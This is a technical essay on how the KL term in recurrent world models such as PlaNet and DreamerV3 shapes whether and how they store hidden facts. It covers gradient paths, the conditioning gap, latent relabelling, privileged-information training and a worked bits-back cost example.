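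Recording the carton can lower the total loss once reconstruction is included. Suppose the carton covers four pixels, like the small lamp in the earlier example. Recording it adds 0.693 nats to the KL term and improves reconstruction by 0.5 nats, so reconstruction alone doesn't justify it. But remembering the carton also lowers the later loss by 0.368 nats, which brings the total benefit to 0.868 nats, so the best encoder records it. A twenty-pixel carton is worth recording for reconstruction alone, and keeping it in memory until the fridge opens lowers the loss further with no added penalty. The filter view includes the penalty for putting a fact into the latent but omits the later reduction in loss.

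### How the gradient reaches the memory

Gradient descent still has to find this solution. We can trace the part of the gradient that passes through the prior when the carton is in view at step $t$ and the fridge is open at step $t+k$.

If the prior network uses the logistic function to turn a score into a probability $p$, the derivative of the KL term with respect to the score is $p - q$, where $q$ is the posterior probability. On mornings with a carton, $q$ is 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, so the derivative averages $p - 0.9$, which is zero only when $p = 0.9$. Training therefore pushes the prior towards the answer that Bayes' rule gives, although nobody supplies the rule or labels the mornings.

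The prior can only give 90% on some mornings and 10% on others if the memory $h_{t+k}$ differs between them. So the gradient continues into the memory and back through every update since the carton was in view:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}_{t+k}}{\partial h_t} = \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}_{t+k}}{\partial h_{t+k}}\;\frac{\partial h_{t+k}}{\partial h_{t+k-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}.$$

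(Other paths run through the latents sampled in between.) Each factor after the first measures how a small change in the memory at one step affects the memory at the next. The gradient trains the recurrent network to preserve the difference between the two kinds of morning each time it updates the memory. It also reaches the encoder through the latent $z_t$, which feeds into $h_{t+1}$. An encoder that ignored the carton can therefore learn to record it because of a surprise $k$ steps later.

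This is consistent with the KL term training the prior to predict only one step ahead. The prior only has to predict one step without a new observation, but the gradient can run back through many memory updates. The term therefore trains the model to remember over long periods in which observations keep arriving, which is a different skill from imagining far ahead.

A good enough prior can substitute for a missing observation. *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models* (Karamzade, Kalsi and colleagues, 2024) adapts DreamerV3 to agents that receive every observation several steps late. In one design, the model rolls the prior forward from the last latent it could compute, and the policy acts on the predicted latent. Like training a policy in imagination, this depends on the KL term keeping prior and posterior states similar.

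### When prediction is enough for control

There is a theorem behind the idea that a model which predicts well has remembered enough. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, define an *information state* as a summary $Z_t$ of the history $H_t$ that satisfies two conditions for every history and every action $A_t$:

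$$\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid H_t, A_t] = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid Z_t, A_t], \qquad P(Z_{t+1} \mid H_t, A_t) = P(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t, A_t).$$

The summary must predict the reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. It meets the second condition if the agent can update it from the previous summary, the action and the new observation, and if it predicts the next observation as well as the full history does. This version of the conditions is close to what an RSSM is trained to meet.

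Subramanian and colleagues prove that a policy that receives only an information state can do as well as the best policy with access to the whole history. The proof works backwards from the last step. If the best achievable future reward from step $t+1$ depends only on $Z_{t+1}$, then $Z_t$ is enough to predict both the immediate reward and the reward after it, so the best action at step $t$ depends only on $Z_t$. If a summary meets the conditions only approximately, the loss in reward is bounded.

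The belief state and the full history are both information states, so an information state need not look like a probability distribution. The theorem also doesn't show that training an RSSM produces an information state. Its conditions must hold for every possible history, but training lowers an average loss on recorded data. An RSSM's state also includes a random sample, so it isn't a function of the history alone.

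The guarantee doesn't cover facts that have no bearing on rewards or observations. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of an environment with two independent parts, both visible, in which the reward depends on only one. That part alone is an information state, even though it can't predict all of the next observation. A model trained to predict observations would have to track the other part too. But milk in a fridge that nobody ever opens affects neither rewards nor observations, so a model could make perfect predictions without encoding it.

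Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) connect this theory to the KL term in *Bridging State and History Representations*. They group PlaNet with other methods that predict rewards, reconstruct observations and predict the next latent, with the KL term as the loss for predicting the latent. They point out that this loss needs others beside it, because a constant latent predicts itself perfectly. This agrees with the break-even result in the kitchen. They also prove that in a random environment the loss is only an upper bound on the ideal one. For the KL divergence, the gap between the two is the information part of the identity in the previous section, so even a perfect prior is penalized when something unpredictable happens.

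Ni and colleagues also tested prediction as a way of training memory. They used 20 small grid worlds in which the agent sees only part of the grid and receives a reward only on finishing the task. Averaged over the tasks, adding a loss for predicting the next latent clearly improved a standard agent with a recurrent memory. Predicting the next observation helped even more. Both losses were squared errors, so the results are evidence that prediction trains useful memories, but not about the KL term in particular.

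### PlaNet's ablations

In an ablation, Hafner and colleagues trained a version of PlaNet with a purely stochastic latent state. The KL term gave it the same incentive to remember as the full RSSM, but it did worse. That incentive is not enough if noise at every step makes the information hard to retain.

The deterministic version, which did not learn, had no sampled latents and therefore no KL term. Because the comparison removed both the randomness and the KL term, it can't separate their effects. Hafner and colleagues suggest that noise may also have made the planner's choices more robust. All of these comparisons measured how well the agent performed, not what its memory contained.

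They designed the multi-step loss, called *latent overshooting*, because a model with limited capacity may be best at one-step predictions without being best at longer ones. Its KL part averages over prediction distances up to $D$:

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \beta_d\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid z_{t-d})\big)\big],$$

where the model computes $p(z_t \mid z_{t-d})$ by rolling the prior forward $d$ steps without observations, and $\beta_d$ sets the weight of each distance. For distances above one, the gradient trains only the prior, so a vague long-range prediction can't drag the posterior towards it. The gains came in other models, such as one with separate recurrent networks for encoding and decoding, and not in the RSSM.

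Later versions of Dreamer kept both the split between memory and latent and the one-step comparison. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) gives the DreamerV3 loss, which contains prediction losses and two copies of the one-step KL term, but no multi-step term. One copy trains the prior towards the posterior with weight 1, and the other trains the posterior towards the prior with weight 0.1.

### Hidden cards

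NashDreamer extends DreamerV3 to two-player games where players hide things from each other, such as cards or ship positions. During training, its central world model receives both players' actions and observations. A separate recurrent network for each player receives only what that player has seen, and the policy acts on that network's output.

An opponent's card is therefore hidden from the player but not from the central model. Holeček and Lisý assume that everything the two players have jointly seen and done determines the state of the game. Only chance events that neither player has observed could still be hidden from the model, and under their theory, the model can treat such an event as happening when a player first sees the result. For prediction, a card that has lain face down since the start is equivalent to one drawn at random when it is turned over.

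Under these assumptions, Holeček and Lisý prove that the lowest average KL at each step, for a model that reconstructs everything perfectly, is the entropy of the chance event at that step. This entropy is the average surprise of somebody who knows the odds, and it is zero if nothing random happens. The result is the strongest case for the tracking view, because a model that forgot something it needed would have a higher KL than chance alone explains. In five-card Goofspiel, a bidding game with secret bids and no randomness, the errors in imagined games did fall close to zero.

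The agents' results were mixed. Holeček and Lisý measured exploitability, which is how much the players could gain in total if each switched to the best reply to the other's strategy. They ran two learning algorithms, RNaD and MMD, with and without the world model. In a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, RNaD with the model needed about a quarter as many real interactions to match its final result without the model. In 13-card Goofspiel, the model lowered RNaD's estimated exploitability from 0.356 to 0.168, though results varied widely between runs. In Battleship, the model helped MMD, lowering its exploitability from 1.022 to 0.817, but made no difference to RNaD by the end of training.

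In Leduc poker, a small six-card game, the model with its default settings made the agent worse. The deal of two private cards has 30 equally likely outcomes, so a perfect model would have a KL of $\ln 30$, or 3.40 nats, at the deal. When the public card appears, four outcomes remain, so the ideal KL is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. The table shows the results for different weights on the two copies of the KL term.

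| Weight restraining the posterior | Weight training the prior | KL at the deal | KL at the public card | Share of the prior on impossible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.45 | 43% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 1.45 | 7% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 3.45 | 2.4 | 63% |

With the default weights, the latent recorded less than half of the information in the deal. Holeček and Lisý prove that a latent can omit information even at the optimum. In their example, one of 101 equally likely outcomes slightly changes a later observation and reward. Recording the outcome raises the loss by $1.1 \times \ln 101$, or about 5.08 nats, while ignoring it raises the loss by at most 0.94. The same reasoning applies to the small lamp, and it can apply to a hidden card.

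Removing the restraint on the posterior made the latent distinguish every deal, but the prior then put most of its probability on latents that matched no possible outcome. Holeček and Lisý think the posterior kept changing during training, too fast for the prior to match it. This variant also played worst in the later stages of training. Some restraint on the posterior therefore seems necessary for the prior to learn to predict it, so the two effects of the KL term do not only work against each other.

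However, I hesitate to treat these games as a test of memory. In the main experiments, each observation already summarized everything the player had seen, so the model had little need to remember it. A check in five-card Goofspiel without these summaries gave similar results, but that is only one small game.

The KL term penalises surprise, but it can't supply information that is missing from the observations. Holeček and Lisý gave each player a separate world model that received only that player's actions and observations, and tested the models on rock-paper-scissors with altered payoffs. The models learned to predict everything except the reward, where their average error rose to about 1.0, while the centralised model's error fell to zero. The reward depended on the opponent's move, which the separate models never saw, and the opponent's strategy kept changing.

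### How far back the incentive reaches

PlaNet was trained on sequences of 50 steps. If the carton and the open fridge are more than 50 steps apart, no training sequence contains both, so no gradient connects them. Even within a sequence, the gradient can fade. If each memory update multiplies it by 0.9, about 0.5% of it is left after 50 steps.

Holeček and Lisý found this problem in DreamerV3 itself, using a single-player card game where the agent must match cards in order. They report that training on fragments of games, with a short run-up to rebuild the memory, discards history the model needs, so the model fails to learn the game's structure. When they trained DreamerV3 on complete games and blocked illegal moves, it learned the optimal policy within 1,000 training steps. They also considered starting each fragment from a stored internal state, but rejected this partly because stored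 states lose their meaning as the network changes.

The incentive is also weaker when the hidden fact rarely matters. If the tenant opens the fridge in only one training sequence out of a hundred, remembering the bin saves an average of 0.0037 nats per sequence. In an image with thousands of pixels, a tiny improvement in drawing the wallpaper could reduce the loss by more. The KL term therefore trains a model to track only the hidden facts that affect its observations often and soon.

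### Predicting without representing the cause

Even a strong incentive rewards only a correct prediction of the next latent. The memory could store the tenant's 90%, or it could store only that there was a carton in the bin, with the prior network computing the 90% when somebody reaches for the fridge door. Both versions give the same prior when the door opens, so they have the same KL term.

A model of Leduc poker delayed representing a hidden fact. In a variant of the model whose latent was a single variable with 34 possible values, the latent recorded the first player's card on the first turn and the second player's card a turn later, although both cards were in the model's input from the deal. Holeček and Lisý found that this delay hurt the agent's play surprisingly little. Good play is therefore weak evidence that a model represents a hidden fact as soon as it could. Probes test for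 such facts directly, but researchers must first choose which internal variable to probe, and they disagree about which one counts as the model's belief.

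## The view that the KL term does not settle where or how hidden facts are stored

The KL term compares two probability distributions over the latent. Its value depends on the probabilities they give each outcome, but not on what the outcomes stand for. A model can therefore store a hidden fact in many codes, some easy for a probe to read and some very hard, all with the same KL term. On this third view, the term affects how much information a model takes in and keeps, but doesn't determine where or in what form the model stores it.

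Treating the encoder's output as a belief can mislead even someone who has worked out how it encodes facts. The KL term is part of a lower bound that is generally loose for an RSSM, and the encoder that scores best on a loose bound may not give the estimate that Bayes' rule would give.

### Relabelling the latent

Suppose one model of the kitchen has a latent that is 1 when the milk is gone and 0 when there is some left. Another model uses this code on even-numbered days and the reverse code on odd-numbered days, and its memory keeps track of the date. When a carton turns up on an odd day, the alternating model's posterior gives 0.9 to the value 0 rather than to the value 1. Its KL term is

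$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} \approx 0.368 \text{ nats},$$

which is the same sum as before with its terms in the other order.

This works for any invertible relabelling, including one that changes with the memory. For each $h_t$, let $g_{h_t}$ be an invertible map on latents, and let $z' = g_{h_t}(z)$. Apply the map to both the posterior and the prior. If the latent is discrete, each value takes its two probabilities with it, so only the order of the sum changes. If it is continuous, both densities shrink or grow by the same local stretching factor $J(z) = |\det \partial g_{h_t}/\partial z|$, which cancels:

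$$\mathrm{KL}(q' \,\|\, p') = \int q'(z') \ln\frac{q'(z')}{p'(z')}\,dz'$$

$$= \int \frac{q(z)}{J(z)} \ln\frac{q(z)/J(z)}{p(z)/J(z)}\; J(z)\,dz = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The rest of the loss can stay the same too. The decoder, the reward head and the memory update all receive the memory along with the latent, so each can undo the relabelling before using the latent. Their outputs are then unchanged, and so is the whole ELBO.

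A probe given only the latent would do well on the kitchen model with the fixed code but no better than chance on the alternating model, where the value 1 means "gone" on half of the days and "left" on the other half. Giving the probe the memory as well might not help. If the memory holds the date but nothing about the milk, a linear probe still fails, because the answer depends on a combination of date and latent that no weighted sum can express. A small nonlinear network could learn that combination.

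The Leduc poker model with a single 34-valued latent could order its values in $34!$ ways, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, each giving a different code, and could use a different order for every memory. The KL term constrains the code in the memory even less, because it doesn't compare distributions over $h_t$.

In practice, the architecture rules out some relabellings. PlaNet's latent is a Gaussian with independent dimensions, and a nonlinear map would turn it into a distribution that the prior network can't produce. Shifting, stretching or reordering the dimensions is still possible. Categorical latents allow every reordering of a variable's values.

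Training probably rules out many more. The alternating code requires extra computation in the decoder, the reward head and the memory update, and gradient descent in a network of limited size may never find it. So I don't expect real models to scramble their latents like this for no reason. But any pressure towards a simple code comes from the networks' capacity and the way they learn, not from the KL term, and a code that is simple for the model's own decoder may still be hard for a probe to read. Identifiability results, which prove that data determine a latent up to harmless relabellings, need additional assumptions.

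### Memory or latent

The KL term also does not determine which of the model's two internal states holds a fact. As the discussion of the filter view showed, the term can be the same whether or not a fact in the memory is also copied into the latent. Some later designs specify this explicitly.

*KalMamba* (Becker, Freymuth and Neumann, 2024) describes R2I, a relative of the RSSM. Its encoder receives only the current observation, and not the memory, so that all the time steps of a sequence can be processed in parallel. The latent therefore can't hold anything that the current image doesn't show, and whatever the model retains about the contents of a closed fridge has to be in the memory. The paper reports that R2I still excels at memory tasks, though it copes badly with noisy or missing observations.

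Becker and colleagues' own model, KalMamba, is meant to keep its belief in the latent. A large sequence network processes the past observations and actions and determines how the latent changes. Becker and colleagues warn that, in a naive version of this design, information can bypass the latent through the sequence network. To prevent this, they reduce the network's output to a vector the same size as the latent and add a penalty that pulls the vector towards the mean of the filtering estimate. Their training objective already compares the latent's posterior with its prior, but they still needed a separate mechanism to stop information from bypassing the latent.

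### What a filtering encoder leaves out

Earlier work had identified two causes of the ELBO's shortfall. The encoder's distributions may have too simple a shape to match the true posterior, or the network may fail to find the best distribution of that shape. Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021) identified a third, which they named the conditioning gap, in *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*. This gap can arise when the encoder doesn't receive everything the true posterior depends on, and a bigger network can't make up for the missing input.

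They list PlaNet, which uses a filtering encoder, among the affected models. Newer RSSMs have the same limitation. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026), on simulated driving, and *ELVIS* (2026), on long-horizon planning from images, both use filtering encoders.

To see what the missing input does, take one time step and leave out the actions. Many futures could follow the same memory and observation, and the true posterior is different for each, but the encoder has to give one answer for all of them. Its average shortfall is

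$$\mathbb{E}_{o_{>t}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t, o_{\ge t})\big)\Big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, \omega(z_t)\big) - \ln Z,$$

$$\text{where}\quad \omega(z_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{o_{>t}}\big[\ln p(z_t \mid h_t, o_{\ge t})\big]\Big).$$

The futures enter the divergence only through the logarithm of the true posterior, so we can average that logarithm over the futures first. Exponentiating the average and dividing the result by its total $Z$ gives the distribution $\omega$. The encoder does best by outputting $\omega$, which leaves a shortfall of $-\ln Z$. The conditioning gap is the average of this shortfall.

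But $\omega$ differs from the filtering estimate, which by Bayes' rule is the ordinary average of the true posteriors over all futures. $\omega$ is a normalised product of those posteriors, so a value that is nearly impossible in one plausible future can get almost no probability under $\omega$, however likely it is in the other futures.

Suppose the latent stands for how much milk is in the fridge this morning, and two later events are equally likely. Either a flatmate brings home a new carton, which suggests there was none, or the flatmate pours a large glass, which suggests there was plenty.

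| Distribution over this morning's milk | None | A little | Plenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posterior if the flatmate buys milk | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| True posterior if the flatmate pours a glass | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| Filtering estimate (the average) | 40.5% | 19% | 40.5% |
| Best encoder under the ELBO | 24% | 52% | 24% |

The correct filtering estimate gives "a little" the lowest probability of any answer, but the best-scoring encoder gives it the highest. The encoder's average shortfall is 1.00 nats, compared with 1.22 for the filtering estimate, so training the encoder with this model held fixed would push it away from the correct belief.

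Training can also change the model. Bayer and colleagues show that the model with the best ELBO generally differs from the model with the highest likelihood. With a filtering encoder, the two coincide only if later observations add nothing to what the encoder could already infer about the latent. This creates an incentive to learn latents for which that is true, such as latents that record the evidence instead of the hidden fact. Opening the fridge in the evening changes the best estimate of whether the milk was gone that morning, but not of whether there was a carton in the bin. A latent that records the carton therefore has no conditioning gap, while a latent that stands for the milk does. The worked example in the next section includes the size of this gap.

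Bayer and colleagues measured the effect on data with real uncertainty. They treated each handwritten digit in MNIST as a sequence of rows from top to bottom, so the first few rows could belong to a 3, an 8, a 9 or a 0. An encoder that received the whole image reached a bound of −88.45 nats, against −98.99 for a filtering encoder. They also generated 10,000 digits from each model and sorted them with a classifier. Only the digits 1 and 3 appeared at the right frequencies in the samples from the model trained with filtering.

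They also compared predictions of drone flights and traffic speeds. To judge the learned models rather than the encoders, they inferred every model's starting state with the same separate filtering algorithm. Predictions from the fully informed models were generally more concentrated around what happened. But on the traffic test set, an encoder that saw seven steps ahead, and only when inferring the initial latent, did about as well as one that saw everything (−2.75 and −2.78, against −2.97 for pure filtering). So seeing a little of the future may be enough to close most of the gap between filtering and full information.

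### Overestimated randomness

*On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Becker and Neumann, 2022) examined how the missing observations affect the prior. In its example, someone holding a box tells you there is a hamster inside. You believe them, and then a cat jumps out. Normally you would conclude that the person had lied. But an RSSM can't revise its estimate for the earlier step, so it has to attribute the surprise to a change between the two steps, and it learns that hamsters sometimes turn into cats.

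The model overestimates *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness or from facts the agent can't observe. *Epistemic* uncertainty, by contrast, comes from having too little data.

Becker and Neumann tested this on a simulated system with a four-dimensional state, linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. They generated 1,000 sequences of 50 steps and trained the same model once with a filtering objective and once with a smoothing objective. Smoothing recovered the true variance of the dynamics noise, 0.01, while filtering gave a much larger value. Smoothing also made the learned dynamics about ten times closer to the true dynamics. The filtering encoder estimated the state less accurately than an ideal filter given the same observations, which fits Bayer and colleagues' result that such an encoder doesn't learn to be a filter.

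This test may overstate the problem for a full RSSM. Becker and Neumann fixed the relation between states and observations at its true value, so training could not change what the latent stood for. An RSSM's latent could record "the person said hamster" instead of "there is a hamster", and the cat would then not require the model to revise it. The KL term does not determine whether a trained RSSM encodes the information this way.

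### Training with smoothing

Becker and Neumann tried the obvious remedy of giving the RSSM's encoder information from later in the sequence during training. They added a recurrent network that reads the sequence backwards and passes a summary to the encoder. Agents built on this smoothing RSSM scored lower than agents built on the ordinary one.

They then designed a different model, the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network (VRKN). Its latent dynamics are linear at each step, with Gaussian noise, so standard formulas (Kalman filtering and smoothing) can compute the latent's distribution. The model uses smoothing in training and filtering when it acts. Both use the same learned components, so good smoothing estimates require good filtering estimates. The VRKN has no separate deterministic memory. It represents epistemic uncertainty with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of its dynamics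 network.

VRKN agents did about as well as RSSM agents on standard simulated control tasks. They outperformed RSSM agents when Becker and Neumann made information harder to get by covering parts of the image with moving discs or walls, supplying an image only every four to eight steps, or combining occasional images with frequent readings from the robot's own sensors. When images were missing, this advantage was larger if the agent's actions were also noisy.

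The VRKN differs from the RSSM in several ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of smoothing. Comparing the standard RSSM with the smoothing RSSM is closer to a controlled test, and the smoothing version did worse. The VRKN results do show that a model without the RSSM's filtering assumption can match the RSSM on ordinary tasks and beat it on tasks with more uncertainty.

### Why RSSMs work despite the gap

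RSSM agents have done very well on many benchmarks, so the gap may often be harmless. Bayer and colleagues point out that it vanishes if either the previous latent or the current observation fully determines the current latent. They suspect that such cases are overrepresented in the usual test environments, many of which have deterministic dynamics. That would explain why several earlier studies found little benefit from giving the encoder future observations.

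Becker and Neumann also argue that the gap helps. A policy trained inside a model can exploit the model's mistakes, especially in situations that are rare in the model's training data. Overestimating randomness makes the model less confident and so less likely to mislead the policy. Their evidence is that the VRKN could not compete with the RSSM without dropout, which plays a similar role. But dropout did not fix the smoothing RSSM. Becker and Neumann attribute that failure to the extra backward network, so the idea that the RSSM benefits from accidental regularisation is plausible but not established.

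An agent can score well with a poor estimate of the hidden state. In one task with occlusions, the agent has to catch a ball in a cup. In one example sequence, the ball was partly visible in most of the images, but the RSSM's reconstructions didn't show where it was, while the VRKN's did. The VRKN's reconstructions were much better overall, yet its rewards were only slightly higher than the RSSM's.

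### Decoding facts that the encoder never sees

A simulator can supply the hidden facts during training, so a more direct approach is to make the model reconstruct them. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2023), in *Informed POMDP*, did this with a version of DreamerV3 called Informed Dreamer. Its decoder reconstructs *privileged information* $i_t$, which is available only during training and includes everything relevant in the observation. The encoder still receives only the observation, because the agent will have to act without the privileged information. The objective at each step is

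$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(r_t, i_t \mid h_t, z_t)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big).$$

The results depended heavily on the environment. Informed Dreamer ended with higher scores than Dreamer in 13 of 18 control tasks where the agent could observe only velocities, and in 7 of 10 tasks from Pop Gym, a benchmark for memory and partial observability. It did significantly better on two tasks that required remembering something over many steps. But it beat Dreamer in only 2 of 18 control tasks with flickering images. Lambrechts and colleagues already suspected in 2023 that the bound was loose and suggested adding an encoder for the privileged information.

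A larger team returned to the problem three years later. Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues (2026), in *Reinformed Dreamer*, use $z$ for the memory, $e$ for the latent and $h$ for the full history. In the notation used here, and leaving out the actions, they show that the objective falls short of the log-likelihood of $r_t$ and $i_t$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_{o_t \mid i_t}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_{1:t} \mid o_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(z_{1:t} \mid o_{1:t-1}, r_t, i_t)\big)\Big].$$

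Part of this is the conditioning gap, which arises because the encoder produced the earlier latents without access to what came later. The other part is what Lambrechts and colleagues call the *information gap*. The true posterior depends on the privileged information and the reward, but the encoder receives neither.

Suppose the decoder has to reconstruct the contents of a closed fridge. The current image contains no information about them, so neither does the latest sample from the encoder. The decoder can only make its best guess from the memory. Lambrechts and colleagues compare this to posterior collapse and note that the decoder, a Gaussian with fixed variance, learns only the average.

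The average is sometimes a good answer. If the decoder's target is 1 for "gone" and 0 for "left", the average after seeing the carton is 0.9, which is the tenant's belief. But if a ball is equally likely to be on the far left or the far right, the average puts it in the middle, where it never is. Imagined states have the same problem because they don't contain one definite possibility or the other.

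### Adding a privileged encoder

Reinformed Dreamer adds an encoder that receives the privileged information, $\tilde q(z_t \mid h_t, i_t)$, and uses it only in training. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde q}\big[\ln p(r_t, i_t \mid h_t, z_t)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde q(z_t \mid h_t, i_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)$$

$$+\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(r_t, i_t \mid h_t, z_t)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big),$$

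with a further average over observations in the second line. The two KL terms pull the prior and the privileged encoder towards each other, and do the same for the prior and the ordinary encoder. Lambrechts and colleagues call this latent guidance. The memory still updates from the ordinary encoder's samples, so the agent can act without privileged information. The new encoder shrinks the information gap, but part of the conditioning gap can remain.

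In the kitchen, the privileged encoder sees inside the fridge at every training step, even while the door is closed. If its latent records what is there, the prior has to predict it from memory. Remembering what was in the bin then lowers the unmodified KL term by an average of 0.368 nats at every step, not only when somebody opens the fridge, so the model has a much stronger incentive to remember.

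*Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Springer and colleagues, 2024) had already used privileged information differently. Its method, Scaffolder, trains two complete world models, one on ordinary observations and one that also receives the privileged sensors. During imagination, the privileged model predicts the next state and decodes an ordinary observation from it. The ordinary model encodes that observation, and the policy acts on the result. Across ten simulated robot tasks, Scaffolder closed 79% of the performance gap between a DreamerV3 agent without the extra sensors and one that always had them.

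Hu and colleagues also found that Informed Dreamer tended to do badly when the ordinary observations revealed little about the privileged ones, as one would expect from the information gap. One example was a task in which a robot arm had to pick up a block it couldn't see.

Lambrechts and colleagues compared all four methods on three suites: a mountain navigation task in four versions, the 10 Pop Gym tasks, and the 18 control tasks with only velocities visible. They trained each method five times per environment, for a million steps.

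| Method | What the encoder receives | Training time relative to Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Observation | 100% |
| Informed Dreamer | Observation | 99–100% |
| Reinformed Dreamer | Observation, with a second encoder for privileged information | 118–122% |
| Scaffolder | Observation in one world model, privileged sensors as well in the other | 182–217% |

Reinformed Dreamer matched or beat both Dreamer and Informed Dreamer in all but four of the 32 environments. It matched or beat Scaffolder in most of them, but lost to it in two of the mountain tasks and two of the control tasks. With only five runs each, small differences could be due to chance. Still, the privileged encoder seems to give most of Scaffolder's benefit while adding about 20% to Dreamer's training time, whereas Scaffolder adds roughly 80–120%.

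Even privileged information doesn't determine the code. The Reinformed objective stays exactly the same if the same relabelling applies to the prior and both encoders and the other networks undo it. But training also produces a decoder that can translate the code into the facts the simulator supplied. For any other hidden fact, a researcher would still need a probe to find the code.

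## Does the best-scoring model hide an unobserved fact? A worked example

A probe can find the code for a fact only if the model has stored that fact. Whether the best-scoring model stores a hidden fact depends on whether the fact left a trace in the model's data and whether it affects anything the model must predict later. Hidden facts therefore fall into three kinds, called untraced, idle and useful below.

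### Untraced, idle and useful facts

An *untraced* fact leaves nothing in the data. The tenant's neighbour also has a fridge, and nothing the tenant sees or does depends on what is in it. A model computes its state from observations, actions and random numbers, so for any such fact $u$,

$$I\big((h_t, z_t); u\big) \;\le\; I\big((o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1}); u\big).$$

This is the data-processing inequality from information theory: processing data cannot add information about whatever produced the data. If the right side is zero, so is the left, and no change to the loss can alter that. The model's weights can still hold a base rate, such as the share of fridges without milk, but beyond that the model has no information about this particular fridge. If the decoder had to reconstruct the fact during training, as Lambrechts and colleagues do with privileged information, the model would learn only that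 base rate. The data includes actions, so if the recordings came from somebody who could see into the neighbour's fridge, that person's actions might carry some information about what was in it.

An *idle* fact leaves a trace but doesn't affect anything the model later has to predict. For example, an empty carton is evidence about the milk even if nobody ever opens the fridge. A *useful* fact leaves a trace and also affects later observations or rewards.

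In *AI in a vat*, a paper on simplifying simulated worlds for testing AI agents, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) precisely distinguish idle facts from useful ones. They treat two histories as equivalent if both give the same probabilities for all later observations and rewards, under every possible sequence of later actions. A model with one state for each group of equivalent histories is the smallest that can predict perfectly from the past alone. Two histories that differ only in an idle fact belong to the same group, so the smallest model drops the fact. But a model that stores its entire history also predicts perfectly, so a perfect predictor may keep idle facts but doesn't have to.

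The definition covers "every possible sequence of later actions", including those that never appear in the recordings. If the tenant could open the fridge but never does in any recording, the milk is a useful fact by this definition, but tracking it doesn't lower the training loss. So the agent's habits help determine which facts its model learns to track.

### Costing a model in bits

A simplified version of the kitchen example has two steps. Let $u$ be 1 if the milk is gone and 0 if some is left, with equal probability. At step 1, the model receives a clue $c$ (1 if there is a carton in the bin, 0 if not), which equals $u$ with probability 0.9. At step 2, somebody opens the fridge and the model receives $u$.

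The cost of a model is its average negative ELBO, here in bits. This is also the length of a message. Townsend, Bird and Barber (2019), in *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding*, describe a sender who wants to transmit an observation and also has some unrelated bits to send. The sender uses the unrelated bits to make the random choice of a latent from the posterior. The sender then transmits the observation using the decoder's probabilities, and the latent using the prior's. The receiver recovers both, runs the same encoder, and works out which unrelated bits would have led to that latent. Those bits have travelled for free, so the net length is

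$$-\log_2 p(z) - \log_2 p(o \mid z) + \log_2 q(z \mid o),$$

which averages to the negative ELBO. When Townsend and colleagues compressed handwritten digits this way, they needed 1.41 bits per pixel, against the 1.39 that the ELBO predicted.

No model can average less than the entropy of the data. The clue accounts for 1 bit, because a carton is as likely as no carton. Write $H(r)$ for the average surprise, in bits, of an event with probability $r$:

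$$H(r) = -r\log_2 r - (1-r)\log_2(1-r).$$

Somebody who knows the clue needs another $H(0.9) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469$ bits to learn $u$. The minimum is therefore 1.469 bits.

The table gives the loss of five models. In all of them, the latent at step 2 copies $u$, so the loss from encoding $u$ appears in the KL term at that step. Each model's prior and decoder use the best probabilities for its encoder.

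| What the model carries from step 1 to step 2 | KL at step 1 | Reconstructing the clue | KL at step 2 | Total | Total if $u$ never appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.000 |
| The clue | 1.000 | 0 | 0.469 | 1.469 | 1.000 |
| A sampled guess at $u$, from a filtering encoder | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.680 | 1.680 | 1.000 |
| A sampled guess at $u$, from a smoothing encoder | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0 | 1.469 | 1.000 |
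| The clue, in a scrambled code | 1.000 | 0 | 0.469 | 1.469 | 1.000 |

In the two models that carry a guess, the latent at step 1 stands for the milk instead of the carton. The filtering encoder follows Bayes' rule and assigns 90% probability to the value that matches the clue. Only a sample from this distribution reaches the memory. The sample is correct if it matches a correct clue or contradicts a wrong one. This happens with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so the KL term at step 2 is $H(0.82) = 0.680$ bits.

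The smoothing encoder receives the observation of the open fridge before it computes the latent for step 1, so its guess is always right. The scrambled code, which alternates between even and odd days, scores the same as the plain code.

### What the totals favour

The loss is 0.531 bits higher when the model drops the clue than when it keeps it. This difference is exactly the information the clue carries about the milk, so a model that keeps a useful clue scores better. If $u$ never appears, every model has a loss of 1 bit, whether it keeps the clue or drops it. Scrambling the clue doesn't change the total loss in either case.

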